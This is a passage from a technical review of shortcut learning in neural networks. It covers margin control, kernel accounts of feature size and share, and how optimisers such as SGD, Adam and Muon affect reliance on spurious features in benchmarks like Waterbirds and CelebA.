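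The theorems are also weaker for networks. A linear model has only one largest-margin direction, and gradient descent approaches it. For a homogeneous network, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. The largest-margin solution must meet these conditions, but other solutions can meet them too.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, worked out when this distinction matters. They studied two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy from small initial weights. The networks used leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. If the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that −x is in the training set whenever x is, the classifier with the largest margin is linear, and they proved that training converges to it. Simplicity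 bias and margin maximisation then lead to the same classifier.

Without symmetry, the simple solution may not have the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues proved that adding just three points to any linearly separable dataset can make training converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the best available, and the network keeps this classifier however long it trains. Shah and colleagues observed something similar, but on different datasets, and nobody has shown that their networks converged to such a solution.

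The max-margin account is therefore strong for linear models in which both features are linear, where simplicity plays no role. In a network with features of unequal complexity, knowing that training increases the margin is not enough to predict which feature the network will use. Puli and colleagues conclude that a bias towards large margins is unsuitable for "perception tasks", their term for tasks in which something visible in the input determines the label. The conference version of their abstract has the more cautious "may be unsuitable", which fits the evidence better.

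### Equal margins as a remedy

The usual defence against memorising is weight decay. Puli and colleagues tried it on their linear task with 800 coordinates and 1,000 examples. A very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, raised test accuracy to about 50%. A weaker one made no difference, and stronger ones made the model worse than with no penalty. Weight decay may help so little because penalising the norm pushes the model towards the shortcut. With 100 minority examples, using the shortcut plus noise incurs a norm penalty of about 0.51, compared with 1 for the core feature.

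They proposed a different target. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, because the core coordinate is always exactly equal to the label. Their second theorem is a converse. If there are fewer coordinates than training examples, and a linear classifier gives all the training examples exactly the same margin b, then with probability 1 its weights are

w = (0, b, 0, ..., 0)

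Requiring equal margins imposes one equation per example, and a predictor that puts weight only on the core feature satisfies them all. Any weight on the shortcut would make the margins differ between the majority and the minority, and the noise would have to cancel that difference exactly on every example. Random noise cannot do this when there are more examples than coordinates to adjust.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more coordinates than examples. The shortcut-plus-noise classifier from the worked example gives every example a margin of about 1, since the shortcut contributes 1 on the majority, and on the minority the noise adds 2 to the shortcut's −1. With enough noise coordinates, one could make these margins exactly equal, and the classifier could still have a smaller norm than one using the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that more than one classifier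 can then have equal margins, so the result depends on something else, such as weight decay. In the linear task, weight decay could easily lead to the shortcut. Image networks are in the same situation because they have millions of weights and often only thousands of training images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues on other grounds that controlling margins is not enough.

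Puli and colleagues encourage equal margins with losses that fall until the margin m reaches a target and rise beyond it. They call this margin control and give four versions.

- σ-damp applies cross-entropy to m/(1 + e^(m/T)) instead of m. This quantity is largest when m is about 1.28T, so the constant T sets the target.
- σ-stitch is ordinary cross-entropy up to a target u. Beyond that, it replaces m with 2u − m, so the loss climbs back up the way it came down.
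- Marg-log adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f(x)²) to cross-entropy.
- Spectral decoupling adds λ f(x)², the penalty from *Gradient Starvation*.

On the linear task, all four brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it, three of them within 5,000 passes. They also worked for the small neural network, which the second theorem doesn't cover because the network has more weights than training examples.

Spectral decoupling thus has two competing explanations. *Gradient Starvation* derives it as a way to stop strong features from interfering with weak ones, and describes the cancellation as valid for any initial coupling between features. But the cancellation requires a model that can set its output on each training example independently, which takes at least as many weights as examples. The linear model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples, so only the argument from equal margins works for it. The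 loss on every example is lowest at the same margin, and only the weights that use the core feature alone give all examples that margin.

### Scores on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues then tested margin control on three standard datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender, since most of the blond people pictured are women. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of particular demographic groups.

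They compared the four losses with default training and two methods that need two rounds of training. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model misclassifies. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to represent examples with the same label similarly even when their guessed groups differ.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. In each pair, the researchers chose the settings for the first number using validation data with group labels, and for the second using average accuracy across the classes, without group labels.

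| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
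| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every version of margin control beat default training on every dataset. With group labels for tuning, both two-stage methods roughly matched margin control on CivilComments, but only Correct-n-Contrast did so on CelebA. Without group labels, margin control was clearly ahead, and it took no longer than default training. Tuning without group labels is the more realistic test, because someone who has them already knows what the shortcut is.

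But the scores depend heavily on the experimental set-up. For *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds, the table above gives 71.7%, while the comparison by Bayat and colleagues lists 86.7%, taken from the method's original paper. For default training on CelebA, the table gives 72.8% and their comparison lists 47.2%. Both figures in their comparison are for tuning with group labels. Chance also matters with only two runs, and the standard deviation for default training on CelebA was 9.4 points.

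Bayat and colleagues also report better results for their own method. They train two networks on random halves of the data, use each to predict the labels in the other half, and adjust the outputs of a new network during training so that wrongly predicted examples count for more. The method reached 88.1% on Waterbirds with or without group labels, and about 90% on CelebA. So a method that targets memorisation, without aiming for equal margins, can do at least as well as margin control.

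The gains do not show that margin control works on photographs for the same reason it works on the linear task. More than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues gave the two classes different targets or different weights in the loss instead of aiming for equal margins across the whole training set. They tuned these settings on validation data, while default training had no such settings. On Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds, and the smallest group is waterbirds on land. A loss that favours waterbirds can improve accuracy on that group even if the network relies on the background as much as before. Separating the two effects would require comparing margin control with default training that had the same class adjustments.

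CelebA also violates the assumption of a perfect core feature. When Puli and colleagues used σ-damp on a version with equal groups of 5,000 images, and therefore no shortcut, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. Many of the misclassified images had wrong labels, such as blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control still helped on the full dataset. This supports its practical use, but the theory does not predict it, because a network can give a mislabelled image the target margin only by memorising it.

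On Waterbirds, there is more direct evidence that memorisation matters. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much removing each training image would change the network's prediction for that image. After default training, the effect was larger for minority images than for majority images, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them. After training with their own method, the effect was smaller overall and similar for both groups. This supports the claim, shared by the linear-task explanation and gradient starvation, that the network fits the exceptions individually, but it does not show that the network does so because that solution has the smallest norm.

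### Large learning rates as accidental margin control

Puli and colleagues tested default training on CelebA with eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points and exceeded 60% with only two combinations. Each version of margin control stayed above 70% with all eight, although the researchers tuned its own settings separately for each combination.

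They suggest that a large learning rate combined with strong weight decay accidentally controls margins, by making training too unstable for them to grow. Their best default model was trained with the higher learning rate for 13 passes through the data. Its loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority, in both training and test images. A loss of 0.4 on a single example corresponds to a margin of only 0.7. With the lower learning rate, the minority had a higher loss than the majority, and so smaller margins.

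These loss curves fit the explanation, but they would also fit others. A network that stops after 13 passes with a loss of 0.4 has had little chance to memorise anything, whatever the learning rate does to its margins. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* emphasises the large updates from confidently misclassified minority examples more. If those updates are the cause, small, even margins would be a by-product. One could test this by training a network at a large learning rate, continuing at a small one until its margins have grown, and checking whether it returns to the shortcut.

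## Feature size in place of frequency: the eigenvector account revised (2023–2026)

The shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear task is ten times as large as the core feature, but has no advantage in frequency or simplicity. Kernel theory can account for this difference in size. For a linear model the kernel is K(x, x′) = x · x′, so a coordinate that takes the values B and −B adds B² to the kernel for two examples that agree on it and −B² for two that disagree. Doubling a feature's size therefore quadruples its part of the kernel and the speed at which gradient descent learns it. The calculations for circles and spheres could not show this because they assumed data spread equally in all directions. From 2023, several groups dropped that assumption and worked out how a feature's size, and the share of examples that contain it, affect which feature a model uses.

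### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built a data generator that varies how reliably a feature predicts the label separately from how easily a model can extract that feature. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, a core value and a shortcut value. Each value is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a positive number for one class and its negative for the other. The mean's distance from zero sets the predictivity, the probability that the value's sign matches the label. A distance of 1.28 gives 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.

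The generator turns the two numbers into an input by multiplying each one by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then adding the results. Amplification is the main measure of availability and can represent a larger range of values or many copies of the same cue. The generator can also pass a feature through several layers of a random network, which makes the feature harder to recover. When the amplifications were equal, trained networks relied more on the feature that had passed through fewer layers.

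The two values also correlate within each class (0.6), so even the best classifier partly uses the shortcut. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, it gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues evaluated each model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values and calculated a reliance score. The score is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature and 0 for one that follows both equally. To allow for the best classifier's own use of the shortcut, they subtracted its score from the model's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

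The default model was a ReLU network with eight layers of 128 units, trained with squared loss for 100 passes through 3,200 examples. When both features had 90% predictivity, it favored the larger one. With enough amplification, it favored a shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature, and in one example its shortcut bias was 0.53. An amplification ratio of 64 was enough to produce a bias when the shortcut's predictivity was 85% and the core feature's was 90%. In that setting, deeper networks had a larger bias. With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than those with linear units.

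The same thing happened with simple images. Each contained a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two hidden values. A ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, and when the circle was four times as large, it relied more on the circle even though the square predicted the label better. This is a fairly direct reason to expect models to use backgrounds as shortcuts, since backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

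These experiments do not show whether the preference is permanent. If one feature is 64 times as large as another, a single-layer linear model learns it about 4,000 times as fast, so 100 passes may not be enough for a network to learn the smaller one properly. The comparison between linear and nonlinear networks is more informative, because both had the same data and amount of training.

### The theorem about linear and ReLU kernels

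Hermann and colleagues also looked for the effect in the neural tangent kernels of very wide two-layer networks. To simplify the calculation, they shrank the spread within each class almost to zero, which leaves two tight clusters at opposite points. If feature i has its centre at μᵢ before it is amplified by aᵢ, the clusters lie at ±aᵢμᵢ along that feature. The researchers then asked how much the kernel's prediction function changes shape when one feature is rescaled slightly. They define a kernel as having an availability bias if it is more sensitive to one feature than to the other.

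In this limit the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature changes the height of the prediction function but not its shape, so the sensitivity is zero for both features and the linear kernel has no bias. The ReLU kernel, which they replaced with a quadratic approximation, has two eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes their proportions. The first eight derivatives of this change are equally large for both features. The ninth differs by an amount proportional to

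a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

so the ReLU kernel is more sensitive to the feature along which the classes lie further apart. Simulations with the exact ReLU kernel and a small but real spread followed the same pattern.

Hermann and colleagues' reading of this formula as a trade-off between availability (a) and predictivity (μ) is doubtful. Once the spread within each class is close to zero, both features predict the label perfectly wherever their centres are, and μ is only another contribution to the distance between the classes. The formula is better understood as a result about size alone, for two perfectly predictive features.

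Nor does zero sensitivity mean that a linear kernel uses both features equally. The prediction function in this limit is

f(x) = (a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂) / 2(a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)

At the centre of a cluster, each feature's share of the output is proportional to a²μ². If one feature separates the classes ten times as widely as the other, it contributes 99% of the output, the same share as in the four-point task without minority examples. The theorem is correct for the measure it uses, but calling such a predictor "unbiased" is misleading.

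The linear networks in the experiments had little bias for a different reason. When the classes overlap and there are many more examples than directions, the linear function with the lowest squared loss gives the hidden values the same relative weights as the best classifier, however much the features are amplified. If a feature is 64 times larger, its input weight is 64 times smaller.

This is consistent with the failures of linear models in Puli and colleagues' task. The inputs there include hundreds of coordinates of independent noise, which a model can use to memorise minority examples one by one. The generator's inputs have 100 coordinates but vary in only two directions, both of which belong to features. Without noise to use for memorising 3,200 examples, a linear model cannot keep the shortcut and also fit the exceptions.

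### Which of two linear features dominates at first

The generator's features both make mistakes, so it does not directly test the case of a perfect core feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a simple condition that does. They assume a fixed kernel that contains nothing except the two features:

K(x, x′) = β_c yy′ + β_s aa′

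Here y is the label, a is the value of the shortcut (+1 or −1), and β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut in the kernel. The model trains with cross-entropy, so at the start each example has a pull of ½ on average. For the core feature all these pulls point the same way. For the shortcut, the majority pulls one way and the minority the other, so if α is the majority's share of the data, only α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 of the pull remains. The model's average output on an example therefore starts to change at the rate

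½β_c y + ½β_s(2α − 1)a

On a minority example a is the opposite of y, and the two terms work against each other. Its margin at first moves in the wrong direction if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

With a 95% majority, as in Waterbirds, the condition requires the shortcut to be about 11% stronger than the core feature. In a linear model, strength is size squared, so a shortcut only 6% larger is enough. If the two features are equally strong, even one minority example prevents the condition from holding. For evenly spread data, two linear features have equal eigenvalues, but the labels break the tie in favour of the more reliable feature.

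Fazla and Hashemi also let feature strength vary from one example to the next. The loss on a minority example with a faint background and a clear bird can then start to fall immediately, while the loss on other minority examples rises. This may be why networks fit some minority examples much earlier than others.

They checked the condition on a linear model with two inputs, β_c y and β_s a, and report that the minority loss changed as the condition predicts. But β in that model is a feature's size, and the feature's strength in the kernel is β². With a 75% majority, for instance, the theorem therefore puts the boundary where the shortcut is 1.41 times as large as the core feature, not twice as large. The experiment illustrates the trend reasonably well but does not test the exact formula.

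Fazla and Hashemi's measurement on Waterbirds itself is more convincing. They recorded a ResNet-50's average output for landbirds on land during training, separately for the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

The condition applies only to the beginning of training. With squared loss, training on this two-feature kernel still ends at the core feature alone, as in the four-point task, however strong the shortcut is. For the shortcut to survive, the data must contain something this kernel leaves out.

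### The final weight of a cluster

Lim and colleagues propose that the account must also include the variation among examples of the same kind. They treat a dataset as a collection of clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples. Its centre is a distance L_k from the origin, and its members scatter around the centre equally in every direction. The model is linear and trained with squared loss.

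Suppose the centres all lie at right angles to one another. The kernel then has one eigenfunction per cluster, which measures how far an input extends in the direction of that cluster's centre. If V is the average variance within the clusters, the eigenvalue is

λ_k = V + π_k L_k²

Share and size thus replace frequency in determining how quickly the model learns a cluster. A cluster with many members, or with a centre far from zero, has a large eigenvalue, so the model learns it quickly.

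The final weight follows from a short calculation. A weight w in the direction of cluster k gives the centre of that cluster an output of wL_k, where the target is 1 (for a cluster with the label −1, all the signs reverse). It also amplifies the scatter of every example in that direction, whichever cluster the example belongs to. The expected squared loss is therefore the sum, over the clusters, of

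π_k(1 − wL_k)² + Vw²

which is lowest at

w_k = π_k L_k / (V + π_k L_k²)

A cluster with few members gives the model little reason to accept the additional scatter, so its weight stays small.

In this example, four clusters have centres at distance 1. Two majority clusters each contain 45% of the data, and two minority clusters each contain 5%. The table also gives error rates for new examples, calculated assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve.

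| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalue, majority / minority | Final weight, majority / minority | Errors on new examples, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.09 | 16% / 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.3% / 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.451 / 0.051 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0% / 0% |

At a variance of 0.5 the clusters overlap heavily, so the assumption that the labels nearly separate them barely holds. At 0.05 they hardly overlap, but the model still gets twenty times as many minority examples wrong. At 0.001 the difference in weight has almost disappeared. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in the plane. Unequal shares tilted the boundary only if the clusters were widely scattered. For this reason, they criticise the tight-cluster assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theorem.

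Within each row of the table, the feature with the larger eigenvalue is both learned faster and more influential at the end, as Lim and colleagues conclude. But as the variance increases from row to row, the gap between the eigenvalues shrinks while the gap between the final weights grows. At the smallest variance, the majority's eigenvalue is nearly nine times the minority's, and the final weights are almost equal. At the largest, the eigenvalues differ by less than a factor of two and the weights by a factor of five. A large gap in learning speed therefore does not indicate how much of the shortcut will remain.

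They also worry that the formula gives large features less influence, because w_k falls as L_k grows beyond a certain point. I think this concern disappears if we look at outputs instead of weights.

The output at the centre of a cluster is w_k L_k = 1 − V/λ_k, which rises steadily with both size and share.

None of this depends on gradient descent. The weights in the table are those of the best linear predictor under squared loss, so any method that minimises that loss will find them. At a variance of 0.05, equal weights would misclassify 1.3% of each group, while the unequal weights misclassify only 0.9% of all examples. The model does worse on the minority because weights that favour the majority give a lower average error. For models limited to one straight boundary, this account is therefore partly a return to the statistical explanation.

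### Squared loss and a perfect linear core feature

Lim and colleagues use their formula against the view that large margins are the main cause of shortcut learning. Spectral decoupling, one of the margin-control losses, adds a penalty of (λ/2)m² to the cross-entropy of an example with margin m. If λ is very large, all margins stay close to zero, where cross-entropy is nearly a straight line, 0.69 − m/2. Apart from a constant, the total is then

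(λ/2)(m − 1/(2λ))²

This is squared loss with a target of 1/(2λ) instead of 1. The size of the target does not affect the direction of the weights, so a strong penalty leads to the same boundary as squared loss. In their clusters, that boundary leans towards the majority, and controlling margins therefore does not remove the shortcut.

The argument is correct for those clusters, but it does not carry over to a perfect linear core feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study squared loss when the target is a linear function of the core feature plus random noise. If there are at least as many examples as coordinates, and no penalty on the weights, the solution is

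ŵ = w* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

where w* contains the true weights, with zeros for the shortcut, Z is the table of inputs and ε is the noise in the targets. The second term averages zero, so on average the model makes no use of the shortcut. If the target is an exact linear function of the core feature, ε is zero and the model recovers the core feature alone.

In Puli and colleagues' task, the label exactly equals the core coordinate. With 2,000 examples, 1,000 coordinates and five minority examples, the max-margin classifier relies on the shortcut and memorises those five. Training with squared loss on the same data gives the core coordinate a weight of 1 and all other coordinates a weight of 0. Squared loss is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly 1, and by Puli and colleagues' theorem on equal margins, only the core feature can provide that when examples outnumber coordinates.

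Squared loss also converges in reasonable time. By a rough calculation from the eigenvalues, about 2,500 steps would remove 99% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error in the run with 300 coordinates, whereas 50,000 passes with cross-entropy left the model worse than guessing on the test data. A strong output penalty should therefore work very well on this task, as it did in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

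Two changes to the task make the model rely on the shortcut again. One is to have more coordinates than examples, which also removes the guarantee for equal margins. With 10,000 coordinates instead of 1,000, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest of the many exact solutions. The shortcut then contributes about 0.95 to the margin of a majority example and the core feature only 0.01, by the same kind of calculation as for the max-margin classifier, so the choice of loss no longer prevents reliance on the shortcut.

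The other change is to add noise to the inputs, so that the label is no longer an exact linear function of them. Suppose the shortcut is 95% reliable and ten times as large as the core feature, both coordinates carry noise with a variance of 0.1, and there is unlimited data. A classifier using only the core coordinate would still classify 99.9% of examples correctly. Yet in the squared-loss solution, the core feature contributes 0.66 to the output and the shortcut contributes 0.31, and the solution misclassifies 4.7% of minority examples. The best possible classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat, misclassifies about 0.35%.

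With that much data, ordinary cross-entropy would come close to the best classifier, because the log-odds of the label are almost linear in the two inputs. A strong output penalty would make the model worse. Controlling margins thus helps when a model memorises exceptions to an exact rule, but it can hurt when the core feature is noisy.

For squared loss, adding a penalty of λ times the squared weights gives exactly the same solution as adding noise of variance λ to every input coordinate, so the figures of 0.66 and 0.31 also apply to noiseless data with a penalty of 0.1. Bombari and Mondelli prove a general version of this for inputs with many coordinates. They find that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases use of the shortcut. Tuning weight decay for ordinary test accuracy therefore tends to leave some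 reliance on the shortcut.

In their analysis, a shortcut is "simple" if it varies little outside a few strong directions. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance. They also prove that a network with fixed random hidden units behaves like a linear model with an additional penalty that depends on the number of units, so a network can act as if it had weight decay even when nobody has added any.

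### Measurements on photographs

Real images do not come with a list of feature sizes. Lim and colleagues therefore measure the availability of a set of labels g through the kernel of the trained network:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Availability is high if the labels line up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. As a check, enlarging a small patch in the corner of handwritten digit images from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels increased the patch's availability.

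For Waterbirds and CelebA, they compared the true labels with a "shortcut label" that described what a pretrained ResNet-18 predicted. The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, with the spread over five runs.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Squared loss | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
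| Spectral decoupling | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

All the differences are positive but small, and for cross-entropy on Waterbirds the spread is three times the difference. The choice of shortcut label is a bigger problem. On Waterbirds, an image is labelled "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water, rather than whenever the background is water. In the training set, this label therefore differs from the true one only on the 56 images of waterbirds on land, which it moves to the landbird class. That class already contains 77% of the training images, so part of the shortcut label's higher availability may come from class imbalance.

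In a further experiment that supports the same conclusion, Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its test predictions were closest to a label based on the background alone, but that label had lower availability than the true label throughout training. The network had first learned to classify every image as a landbird, and the true label is closer to that rule than the background label is. Availability measured this way therefore did not identify the shortcut the network ended up using.

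Pretraining can also reverse which of two features is more available. In pictures of cats and dogs whose fur colour correlated with the label, colour was more available than species to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Species was more available to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, and that network relied on species more. A feature's size in the kernel therefore depends only partly on its size in the original pixels.

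In these experiments, average test accuracy on Waterbirds was about 82% whether the loss was cross-entropy, squared loss or spectral decoupling, which supports the claim that large margins are not the only cause. Puli and colleagues had reported a clear gain from spectral decoupling, but they also adjusted their losses for class imbalance, while Lim and colleagues applied the same penalty to both classes. The class adjustments may have produced part of the gain, although the two groups also used different networks and settings.

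Editing the images directly gives better evidence that size matters. Hermann and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive and varied the background. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when parts of the background were missing and when the background was grey instead of coloured. Blurring the background, which removes its high image frequencies, had the same effect. Results were similar for networks trained from scratch and a pretrained ResNet-50 with a new last layer. Some of these changes affect more than availability, since a larger bird also shows more detail and a background with missing parts is harder to recognise. Together, though, they make a good case that networks rely on the background partly because of its extent and vividness.

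The share of examples matters at least as much. Fazla and Hashemi trained pretrained ResNet-50s on only 10% of the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with a random tenth and 92.7% with a tenth that included every minority image. The second sample had about 240 majority and 240 minority images, so 2α − 1 was close to zero and the shortcut had no initial advantage, however large the background was. The result does not favor the kernel account over other explanations, because balancing the groups also removes the statistical skew and leaves fewer majority images that the shortcut classifies correctly. But it does show that a pretrained network can learn to classify the birds well from fewer than 500 images when the background does not predict the label.

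## Changing the optimiser to test whether simplicity bias causes shortcuts (2025–2026)

The evidence on feature size comes mostly from changing the data. Researchers can also keep the data and network fixed and change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. If shortcut learning comes from gradient descent's preference for simple functions, networks trained with an optimiser that lacks this preference should rely less on shortcuts. Shah and colleagues saw no difference in 2020 when they replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried again with better theories of what networks learn first under each optimiser, and their results conflict.

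### How the optimisers move the weights

SGD subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient is ten times as large moves ten times as far. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves the same distance. Theorists often study a simplified Adam, called signGD, that uses only the sign at every step.

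Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the layer's recent gradients, sets all the non-zero singular values of the average (the strengths of its patterns) to 1 and uses the result to update the weights. To save time, it approximates the singular value decomposition that this requires. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version that uses the exact decomposition of the current gradient alone.

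Suppose the gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is

5.5  4.5
4.5  5.5

This matrix is the sum of a pattern of strength 10, in which the two inputs act together, and a pattern of strength 1, in which they act in opposition. SGD moves ten times as far along the first pattern as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. SignGD replaces all four numbers with 1, which leaves only the first pattern. So Adam evens out individual weights while Muon evens out patterns, and their effects can be quite different.

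### One component at a time, or all together

The clearest theory concerns deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the calculation for two layers, squared loss, tiny initial weights, and inputs that vary equally in all directions. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate components, each with a strength s. If σ is the amount of a component that the network has learned, gradient descent gives

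dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. Each component therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate of 2s, so a moderate difference in strength becomes a large difference in timing. For example, if two components with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the network has learned only about 2% of the weak one when it has learned 99% of the strong one. Between learning the two components, the network passes close to a saddle point, where training seems to stall because the gradient almost vanishes, although the loss could still fall.

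Spectral gradient descent instead gives

σ(t) = t², until σ reaches s

Both components now grow at the same time. The weak one is complete at time 1, when the strong one is a quarter complete, and the strong one is complete at time 2. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025). *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, their paper, proves versions of it for linear networks of any depth.

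In that theory both optimisers end at the same function, so the choice between them matters only if training stops early. An experiment by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues fits this fairly well. They trained a small network on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. Colour accounted for the strongest components of the images and digit shape for weaker ones. The network improved on the minority group much sooner with Muon than with two close relatives of SGD and Adam, and Muon's lead was largest early in training. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language data, where Muon learns rare items better than Adam and common ones equally well.

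### Adam and the coloured patch

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argued that Adam resists simplicity bias. Their theory uses data with two informative coordinates. One class is a single cluster on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes reasonably well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates.

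They analysed a network with one layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, trained on unlimited data. The loss was the negative of the margin, so every example always has equal weight in the gradient and fading gradients play no part. They proved that gradient descent turns every unit towards the horizontal axis and ends with a straight boundary. With signGD, the units that increase the output end up pointing diagonally up or down, and the boundary bends. This happens because the gradient along the vertical coordinate is small but not zero, and signGD ignores its size.

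In a test with finite data and cross-entropy loss, Adam's accuracy was 0.3 points higher than gradient descent's, and 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. The theorem shows that signGD uses a second feature that gradient descent neglects. Both features are reliable in this task, though, so the theorem does not show what happens when one of them is a shortcut.

They used handwritten digits for this. One class contained zeros with a small red patch in the corner, and the other contained ones and twos with a green patch. After training two-layer networks, they swapped the patch colours in the test images. They also trained a linear model on the same task and counted how often each network's predictions matched the linear model's.

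| Optimiser | Accuracy with patch colours swapped | Agreement with the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The Adam network clearly relied less on the patch than the SGD network did. But a network that used only the patch would get every image wrong here, so even the SGD network followed the digit two-thirds of the time.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues take the lower agreement as a sign that Adam's boundary is more nonlinear. I doubt it adds much to what the accuracies already show. SGD's two figures imply that the linear model scored at most about 71%, so a network that scores 86% must disagree with it on at least 15% of the images. The observed disagreement was 16%, barely above that minimum.

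They also used Shah and colleagues' stacked images, in a version where the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised the scores to 71.0% and 84.7%. Both networks had evidently learned a good deal about the photographs without using it. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut.

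In the stacked images, the digit was both easier to learn and less reliable than the other feature. The paper warns that simplicity bias can be useful, and an experiment in which the core feature was the stronger one had the opposite result.

### A faint pixel and a bright one

Dragutinović and colleagues also started from handwritten digits. To each training image they added one lit pixel, whose position depended on the digit, so that the pixel and the digit's shape both predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy for ten passes through the data and tested it on four sets:

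- ordinary test images, with the digit and its matching pixel
- images with the digit alone
- images in which the pixel belonged to a different digit, scored by the digit
- the same mismatched images, scored by the pixel

Comparing the last two scores shows which feature wins when they conflict.

With the pixel at its default intensity of 1, the SGD network's accuracy was the same with and without the pixel for a long time. The two curves separated only around the point where accuracy on the digit alone peaked. With Muon, they separated earlier. By the end of training, the SGD network classified the mismatched images by the digit more often than by the pixel, while the Muon network used the pixel more often. A run ten times as long gave no sign that SGD would eventually switch to the pixel.

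Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the pixel's brightness. SGD did better on the digit when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Adam, too, could do worse than SGD. The same crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. (In the remaining images the pixel was absent rather than wrong, so the network still saw no counterexamples.)

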